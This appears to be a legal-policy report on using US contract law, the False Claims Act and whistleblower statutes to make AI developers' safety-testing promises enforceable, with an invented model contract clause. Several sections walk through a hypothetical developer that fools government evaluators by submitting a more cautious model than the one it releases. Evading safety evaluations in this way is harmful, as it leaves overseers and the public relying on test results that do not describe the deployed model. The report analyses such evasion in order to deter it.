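The office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the laboratory that wrote the cybersecurity controls for defense contractors. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports the two companies renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

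| Developer | Who tests | Date | Legal form made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | CAISI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Memorandum of understanding in 2024, none since |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI | May 2026 | Only the word "agreement" |
| Microsoft | UK AI Security Institute | May 2026 | Only the word "agreement" |

The CAISI agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, and to do joint research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets it test what the models can do without their full safeguards.

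NIST has not published the text of the 2026 agreements. Its announcement mentions no penalty and does not specify whether developers must submit every new model or may choose which to submit. The announcement uses the word "frequently" in describing the removal of safeguards, which suggests that developers have some choice about it. They probably have no duty to act on what CAISI finds, because NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. NIST also mentions no duty to answer testers' questions truthfully, though criminal law partly imposes one.

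A second federal testing arrangement is even harder to assess. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so an employee who suspects that a developer is ignoring it has no published terms to check.

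CAISI's findings have also become harder to see. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the office has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Without published findings, a developer's employee can't compare what the company told CAISI with what CAISI concluded. The secrecy does help a relator in one way, because an unpublished federal report can't trigger the public disclosure bar.

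### Why a deceived tester usually has no false claim

Suppose the hypothetical developer gives CAISI an unusually cautious version of its model and says it plans to release that version. CAISI finds little danger, and the developer then releases a much less cautious one. This deceives the government about safety more directly than skipping a test would, but the developer has not asked the government for money. The same is true if the agreement is a CRADA, under which the laboratory cannot give its partner funds.

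A reverse false claim requires an existing duty to pay the government or hand over property, so it is of little help here. Access to a model running on the developer's own servers looks more like a service than property, though a relator might argue that it is property the developer agreed to hand over. A developer that is free to decline to provide a model also has no established duty to provide it.

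The theory could work if the developer had agreed to pay for the testing, as a CRADA allows. If the fee were $100,000 per model and the developer passed off two models as one, it would have concealed a $100,000 debt. Triple damages would be $300,000 no matter how dangerous the second model was, because they would be based on the unpaid fee.

The False Claims Act is even harder to apply to the British agreement. It protects US federal funds, so a developer that lies to a British tester can be liable under it only if the lie also helps the developer obtain those funds.

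### When a test result helps win a contract

The developer takes a much bigger risk with this deception if it uses CAISI's result to sell the model. If it tells a federal agency that CAISI tested "this model" and found little danger, it has made a false statement to a buyer, and a relator could then argue fraudulent inducement.

This could happen more often if agencies start relying on federal tests to choose what to buy. A solicitation that awarded points for a good CAISI result would be strong evidence that the result mattered to the purchase.

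The relator's case would be harder if the developer never mentioned the test and the agency found the result itself. The false statement would still have influenced the sale, but the developer could argue that it misled only a scientist and did not know a buyer would see the result. An internal email about getting a clean result "for the agency bid" would rebut that defense. The relator would also need to connect the test to the product sold, since an agency may buy a model two versions newer than the one CAISI tested.

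### When the government pays the evaluator

An agency can hire an outside company or a national laboratory to run a test. The evaluator then bills the government, even though the developer doesn't. That bill could be the basis for a False Claims Act suit, whether or not the developer sells the model to the government.

Suppose CAISI pays an evaluation company $400,000 to test the version that a developer is about to release. The developer secretly supplies the cautious version, and the evaluator unknowingly bills for testing the release version. The developer knew the bill would be false, and the False Claims Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another person to submit a false claim, even if they receive none of the money.

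If the test was worthless to CAISI, tripled damages would be $1.2 million. If the government joined the suit, the relator's share would be $180,000 to $300,000, not counting penalties. The developer would argue that it didn't know who was paying for the test, so a message identifying the evaluator as CAISI's contractor would be important evidence. It could also argue for lower damages on the ground that CAISI learned something useful from testing the cautious version.

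The evaluator can also commit fraud. A testing laboratory that bills for 500 runs but performs only 50 has made an ordinary false claim, and its own staff are the most likely to notice.

Contractors operate nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so section 4712's whistleblower protections cover most of the scientists there. The wrongdoing they report doesn't have to be their employer's. A scientist who discovers that a developer supplied the wrong version of a model could report this as a violation of law related to the laboratory's contract. One who finds that the model gives working instructions for a pathogen could report this as a specific danger to the public.

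The CAISI official who manages the evaluator's contract is on the list of protected recipients for the evaluator's staff, but may not be for the developer's employees, because the official probably doesn't manage any contract with the developer.

Section 4712 restricts only the scientist's employer. It would forbid the laboratory to fire the scientist for reporting, even if the developer asked it to, but it would not stop the developer from refusing to work with that laboratory again. A laboratory that depends on developers for access may therefore discourage reports in ways that are hard to prove. If the work is for an intelligence agency, the exception for intelligence contractors may remove the protection. CAISI's own scientists are federal employees, so the Whistleblower Protection Act covers them instead.

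### The crime of lying to a federal tester

When no money is involved, the main law left is 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the federal false-statements statute. It applies to statements in any matter within the jurisdiction of a federal body, and the speaker need not be under oath or have a contract with the government. Prosecutors have to prove three things about the statement:

- It was false, or the speaker concealed a fact by a trick or scheme.
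- The speaker acted knowingly and willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.
- The falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced a decision by the federal body.

The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. A manager who knowingly told CAISI that the cautious version was the release version would probably have committed this crime if they knew that lying to the office was illegal. The statement could influence what CAISI tested next and what it told other agencies. An engineer who uploaded the wrong version by mistake would not have committed the crime.

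Tom's Hardware notes that Congress has never given CAISI permanent legal standing. This is unlikely to give the developer a good defense, because CAISI is part of NIST, which has well-established authority to study and test technology.

Silence is harder to prosecute than lying because courts generally require a legal duty to disclose before they treat silence as criminal concealment. The unpublished terms of the testing agreements could therefore decide a case. A developer that hides a dangerous result could be committing a crime if its agreement requires it to share every such result it already has. If the agreement only permits sharing, a developer that keeps quiet and answers no questions has probably done nothing illegal.

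Section 1001 offers no reward for reporting a lie, and a private person cannot bring a case under it. An employee can go to the FBI or the Justice Department, but prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the administration declined to prosecute to avoid embarrassing a developer, nobody else could pursue the case, whereas a relator can continue a False Claims Act suit that the government declines.

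Another criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1513(e), forbids retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime, and it expressly covers interference with a person's job. It also depends on prosecutors to bring a case, and it doesn't restore the job. To be reinstated, the employee would need to use section 4712, and would have to connect the lie to a federal contract or show a specific danger to the public.

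### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 is one page long, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of it. It commits each company to four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
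3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", firmer language than NIST used for its testing agreements. But the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could hire a friendly auditor, give it a narrow assignment and plausibly claim to have complied. The signatories are supposed to develop standards together, though Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that meeting to do so may raise antitrust concerns.

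The promises became easier to check on December 3, when the companies met members of Trump's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31. An employee will be able to tell whether the company met the deadline for hiring an auditor much more easily than whether its controls are "robust".

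A missed deadline does not create a false claim, because the government pays nothing for the companies' promises and the companies owe it nothing if they break them. A broken promise is also not a false statement under section 1001 if the company intended to keep it when it signed.

A company that lies about its compliance takes on legal risks that it would avoid by openly admitting it missed the date. If it tells the task force in January that it has hired an auditor, and it hasn't, the statement could be a crime. If it puts the same lie in a bid for a federal contract, a relator could again argue fraudulent inducement.

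Section 1001 will matter only if officials ask the companies questions or the companies volunteer information. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. But the task force has told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That instruction doesn't create a contractual duty, but a company that responds with a knowingly false report risks criminal prosecution.

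### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

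METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR may object publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. The biosafety group SecureBio is in the bottom tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar approach.

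Clubic reports that METR is bound by its testing agreements, but the government is not a party to them and pays for none of the work. If Anthropic cut off METR's access, METR might have a complaint under its agreement, but a relator would have no false claim to sue over. Lying to METR would not normally violate section 1001 either, unless METR was gathering the information for a federal body.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague. This should make it hard for the company to punish an employee for breaking confidentiality by telling METR about a skipped test. But section 4712 protects reports only to listed recipients, and METR is not one of them. The list includes company employees responsible for investigating misconduct, but METR's evaluators work for METR even if they have desks at Anthropic. An employee who wants the statute's protection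 would need to send the same report to the compliance office or an inspector general.

METR's evaluators could bring a qui tam suit if they discovered that Anthropic was billing an agency falsely, since a relator need not be an employee. They might also have protection under section 3730(h), which covers contractors and agents, but that would depend on their relationship with Anthropic. They may never see the necessary evidence, however, because their access excludes customer data, which could include an agency's contract and invoices. They might therefore know that a test never happened without knowing that a customer had paid for it.

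An evaluator's warning could still be evidence in a suit brought by someone else. If METR told a developer that a safeguard didn't work, and the developer then billed an agency under a contract that required the safeguard, the developer's managers would find it hard to claim they didn't know. MORSECORP's consultant created the same kind of evidence when it told the company that its cybersecurity score was wrong.

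## What an enforceable safety term would have to say

Neither the GSA clause nor the published part of OpenAI's defense agreement requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before supplying it. An agency that wants this duty has to write it into the contract, and could start from the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI have made to give outside evaluators embedded access (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A promise of access alone is too loose to enforce, because a company could let the evaluators in and release the model before they finish.

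### An illustrative clause

The clause below is invented, including its dates and figures. It would fit the hypothetical $50 million contract.

1. **Framework.** The Framework is the Contractor's safety framework dated January 4, 2027, attached as Exhibit A. A later version changes the Contractor's duties only if the Contracting Officer agrees in writing.
2. **Test.** Before supplying a new version of the model, the Contractor shall give the Evaluator named in Exhibit B access to that version for 15 business days. It shall send the Agency the Evaluator's signed report that the Evaluator completed the cyberattack test in section 4 of the Framework. Any change to the model's weights creates a new version. The Contractor shall keep the test records and a copy of each version for ten years.
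3. **Officer.** The Contractor's head of safety, named in Exhibit B, is responsible for this clause.
4. **Certification.** With each invoice, and at least every 90 days, that officer shall check the test records, list every version supplied with the date of its report, and certify that the list is accurate.
5. **Payment.** Ten percent of each invoice pays for the assurance that the Agency is using a tested model. The Agency owes this amount only if every version supplied in the billing period has a report. The Contractor shall refund any amount it was not owed within 30 days.
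6. **Departures.** If an employee who handles testing, compliance or billing learns that the Contractor supplied a version without a report, the Contractor shall notify the Contracting Officer and the Agency's technical representative within 72 hours. The technical representative oversees this clause.
7. **Subcontracts.** The Contractor shall include this clause in any subcontract under which another company develops, modifies or hosts the model.
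8. **Employees.** The Contractor shall give this clause, and a notice of rights under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, to everyone who trains, tests or releases the model or prepares the invoices.

A vague version might read: "The Contractor shall maintain appropriate safety practices consistent with its published policies, including independent evaluation where suitable, and shall inform the Agency of significant concerns." A relator would struggle to prove that the developer had broken this term, so a suit would probably fail first on falsity.

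| What the vague version lacks | What the developer could say | What becomes hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed framework | "We changed our policy before the release" | Falsity |
| A named test | "We thought evaluation was unsuitable for a minor upgrade" | Falsity and scienter |
| A certificate from a named officer | "Our billing staff knew nothing about testing" | Scienter |
| A link to payment | "The agency would have paid anyway" | Materiality |
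| A refund | "We owed the government nothing" | The debt in a reverse false claim |
| A copy for employees | "She had no reason to think the contract required a test" | Reasonable belief under section 4712 |

### The framework and the test

The first paragraph prevents the developer from weakening its duty by editing a web page. The developer can still publish a new framework for everyone else, but it must follow the old one for this agency until an official agrees to change it.

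The second paragraph requires a completed test but not a good result. A pass mark would protect the agency better, but the parties could then argue for years about whether the evaluator scored the model correctly. Instead, the agency receives the report and can refuse the upgrade if it dislikes the findings. The drawback is that a developer could comply while supplying a model that did badly on the test.

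Because the agency expects a report, it may notice when one is missing and withhold money without a lawsuit. To hide the omission, a developer would have to forge a report, show the evaluator a different version, or leave the untested version off its list. Any of these would be much easier to prove as fraud than saying nothing.

The ten-year rule for records matches the longest period anyone has to bring a False Claims Act suit. Fina and Suzor warn that AI models change so often that the version in dispute may no longer exist when a case begins. A stored copy solves this problem. They also expect developers to resist handing over evidence by claiming trade secrets. A signed report reduces how much of the model's inner workings a court needs to see.

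### The officer and the certificate

In the case against SAIC, the D.C. Circuit refused to let jurors combine what different employees knew. So if a safety researcher knows that a test was skipped and an accountant knows about the invoice, that may not be enough to show that the company knowingly lied. The clause puts both facts in front of one person. If she signs without checking the records, she may be reckless, and recklessness is enough for scienter.

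A named officer also gives employees someone to warn. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. An officer who has to sign a certificate can't safely ignore such a warning from an engineer.

Congress is considering a similar duty for defense suppliers. S. 5601, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require large AI contractors to certify at least every 90 days that what they have told the Pentagon is still accurate (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors would also have to report national security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days.

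Senate bill S. 5601 would apply to companies that have or are seeking defense AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or to use a model from a company that had. The bill is a useful template for a safety term's deadlines and certificates, but it would require companies to report incidents and security practices, not to run a particular test.

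### The payment link

A sentence declaring the test "material" would be weak evidence that it is, as with the anti-discrimination certifications. A separate price for testing is better evidence, because the agency has decided in advance what it will not pay for. In the invented contract, each of the 24 equal invoices is for about $2.08 million, of which about $208,000 depends on testing.

This also gives a court a figure for damages. If six invoices follow an untested upgrade, the government has overpaid by $1.25 million, or $3.75 million when tripled. The developer can no longer argue that the missing test was worth nothing because the chatbot worked. But it can argue that damages should be capped at 10 percent, so an agency that would refuse an untested model should set a higher share.

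The refund creates the established duty to pay that a reverse false claim requires. It should be based on a real price, because courts generally refuse to enforce a sum whose only purpose is to punish. That is a problem for a $1 license, where a 10 percent refund is ten cents. The agency could instead require a fixed payment of, say, $50,000 for each untested version, but it would have to explain why that was a fair estimate of its loss.

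### Notice, subcontractors and employees

The deadline for reporting departures works like the notice duties in the GSA clause, but it begins when any of several employees learns of the problem, so managers gain less by staying uninformed. The term also makes the technical representative responsible for overseeing part of the contract, so a report to that official would be a protected disclosure under section 4712. The representative could be a scientist who understands AI testing.

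The subcontract paragraph applies to subcontractors that supply the model, whereas GSA's flow-down applies to those that handle government data, so the paragraph would bind a developer that sells through a reseller and never sees an agency's prompts. It can't bind a company that only posts a model online for anyone to download, because that company has no subcontract. In that case, the main contractor would have to arrange the test itself.

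Telling employees about the clause takes little effort and may matter more than anything else the clause requires. A researcher who knows that the company skipped a test would then also know that the contract required it.

### Reluctant buyers

An agency that wants fewer restrictions, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic, is unlikely to ask for this clause. If it signs one anyway, its officials may still pay in full after a breach. Fina and Suzor also point out that agencies knowingly accept some uncertainty when they buy AI, so a developer can argue that the government accepted the flaw a relator complains about.

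This clause, however, leaves the agency free to use the model in any lawful way. An agency may also tolerate a model that makes mistakes and still insist on knowing whether anyone tested it. If there is no report, the agency doesn't owe the 10 percent, so an official would have to choose to pay it anyway. But no clause can make an unwilling agency care about testing, and if officials knowingly pay without a report, a suit over later invoices will probably fail.

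Congress could at least require the term in the contract. Vincent describes S. 5601 as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power to help enforce safety standards before broader AI laws pass. Gillibrand argues that the department is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Her party will have more influence from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, which are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

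### Reluctant developers

A developer can respond to enforceable promises by making fewer of them. A contract can hold the developer to one version of its safety framework, but the developer can still publish a vaguer one the next year. California's law limits this somewhat because it requires the largest developers to publish a framework, though they still choose much of its content. An agency can protect itself by copying the test into the contract, so that the duty doesn't depend on what the developer publishes.

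Developers may also refuse the term or stop selling to the government. Reactions to the GSA clause show that this concern is real. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that even after GSA softened its draft, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw "several areas that could hamper technology companies from participating" in government sales. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, welcomed the clearer data rules but acknowledged the tension between protecting the government's information and not deterring vendors.

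A short clause about one test should deter fewer companies than a long list of general duties, especially if they have already promised outside testing. It will still delay them by fifteen business days, or three weeks, which a company that updates its model every month might not accept. The agency could exempt small repairs, but it would have to define them carefully, or companies would classify every upgrade as one.

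Contract terms could help developers defend against antitrust claims. Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies violated antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, according to Lau and colleagues. If an agency separately requires each vendor to complete the same test, that requirement is a good explanation for why the vendors acted alike without agreeing to.

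Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will that the GSA clause's "reasonable efforts" duty could be "broadly interpreted by an administration who wants to advance a certain political agenda". A dated test with a named evaluator leaves officials less room for that, but the risk remains because an agency that can require a cyberattack test can also require a test of political views.

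### Courts and technical evidence

Judges and juries are poorly placed to decide whether an AI model is safe. Fina and Suzor point out that even a model's creators often can't explain its outputs. A contractor could then say it didn't know about a flaw because the flaw emerged without anyone intending it.

The clause avoids most of this by giving a court simpler questions to decide, such as whether the evaluator had the right version for 15 business days and whether it signed the report before the upgrade. A developer can't blame a missing report on the model's unpredictable behavior. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar argument about GSA's bias rules when she called for requirements that contractors and "the relatively educated public" can understand.

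The harder problem is a test that meets the contract but reveals little. A friendly evaluator might ask easy questions and sign the report. California may eventually help. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two relevant bills in September. Under SB 813 the state can certify outside evaluators of AI, and under AB 1405 AI auditors can register with it. A federal contract could require a California-certified evaluator even if the agency is outside California. Certification would exclude some unqualified firms, but a court would still have no easy way to judge a qualified evaluator's choice of questions.

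### Weak suits and patient insiders

A reward may tempt people to sue over trivial breaches. The government can dismiss those suits, and a relator who continues without the government must pay the costs. A precise clause also helps, because a developer with a signed report for every version can end a baseless case early.

The worry that insiders will wait while the bills accumulate is harder to answer. Under the invented clause, the tripled loss on one invoice is about $625,000, and a relator whose case the government joins would receive roughly $94,000 to $156,000, not counting penalties. After six invoices, that share would be about $563,000 to $938,000. Someone who discovers the breach on the first invoice could gain hundreds of thousands of dollars by keeping quiet until the sixth, while agency staff continue to use an untested model.

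The first-to-file rule discourages waiting, since a colleague may sue first. So does the 72-hour notice duty, because the company might report itself before the relator acts. The payment paragraph can also make early reporting less damaging to a suit. If an employee tells the contracting officer and the agency then withholds its 10 percent, the employee has better evidence that the earlier invoices misled the agency about something important to its decision to pay. Some incentive to wait would remain, as it does for any fraud that produces repeated invoices.

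### Classified work

Secrecy makes a breach harder to notice and report. An engineer may not know that a classified contract contains the clause, and the relevant invoices may be classified as well. The contractor whistleblower statutes also exclude much intelligence work.

An agency could reduce the problem by putting the testing duty in an unclassified part of the contract. Whether a company tested a commercial model before an upgrade is often not secret, even if the military's use of the model is. This wouldn't help with a model built only for classified systems, and the public might never hear about a breach involving one.

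### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress could protect employees without relying on contracts. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would bar almost any employer from retaliating against someone for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

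| | Section 4712 | Proposed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of federal contractors and grantees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Is a government contract necessary? | Yes | No |
| Report to an ordinary supervisor | Uncertain | Protected |
| Poor security around a model's weights | Only if it fits one of five categories | Protected if thieves could obtain a state-of-the-art model |
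| Where a complaint starts | An inspector general | The Labor Department |
| Usual wait before going to court | Up to 210 days | 180 days |
| Back pay | The pay lost | Twice the pay lost, with interest |
| Can an employer require arbitration first? | Unsettled | No |

The bill would do less for an employee who reports a broken promise. Skipping a voluntary test violates no federal law, so to be protected, the employee would have to reasonably believe that the company had responded badly to a specific danger. If a contract required the test and the company skipped it but charged for it anyway, the false invoice could itself violate federal law. The contract term would therefore still be useful after the bill passed.

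Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an employer could point to even a cosmetic response and claim that the employee had no protection. They also note that the bill omits violations of state law. An employee who reported that a developer had broken California's requirement to follow its own framework might have no federal protection.

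The bill also has a gap in its coverage of outside evaluators. A METR researcher works for METR, so would probably not meet the bill's definition of a covered individual in relation to the developer being tested. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to people who have access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts disagree about unvested shares. Finally, they would have it presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

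Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute in which such a presumption might matter. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A presumption would make the employer produce its evidence first, but the employee would still have to show that the law protects the kind of objections she raised.

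Twenty-two groups have written to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. Legal 500 still listed Grassley's bill as pending on November 5. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

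Legal 500 notes that the bill offers whistleblowers no reward. That removes the incentive to delay reporting, but a researcher who gives up a well-paid job to report a danger would receive nothing unless the employer had retaliated. The bill would protect employees who report problems, but it would not let them sue a developer for breaking a safety promise.

A bill that imposed safety duties directly would make those protections more useful. The House's FRONTIER Act, as described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. If both bills passed, an employee who reported a breach of those duties would be reporting a violation of federal law and would not need to prove a specific danger.

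### State purchasing terms

States buy AI too, and many have their own false claims acts, though some cover only health programs. California's covers state and local money generally, allows private suits, and can award a relator 25 to 50 percent of the recovery if public prosecutors decline the case. It also prohibits retaliation. A state agency could therefore use much the same clause, with state law in place of section 4712.

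California's act goes further than the federal one on honest mistakes. A company can be liable if it benefits from an accidental false claim, later discovers the error and doesn't disclose it within a reasonable time. That would cover the engineer who wrongly thought an upgrade was too small to test, because the company would have to disclose the error once it discovered it. But the act excludes disputes worth less than $500, so a license sold for a nominal price might not support a case.

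States may be more willing buyers than the current federal government. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after November's elections, according to Lau and colleagues, and governors can often direct their agencies' purchases without new legislation. That could avoid a defeat like the one in Utah, where a Republican bill requiring public safety plans passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

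Federal law could still block a state's contract terms. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although according to a November summary from one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, more protective state laws would stand. A state could argue that a purchasing term is a choice about what to buy rather than a regulation. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in 1993, when it let a Massachusetts agency require builders on its own project to follow a labor agreement. But in 1986 the Court had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the state was punishing them for conduct unrelated to its purchases.

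A clause requiring a test of the model the state is buying looks like the Massachusetts case, while one requiring the developer to test every model it releases anywhere looks more like the Wisconsin case. Congress could forbid either clause if it wrote the ban clearly enough.
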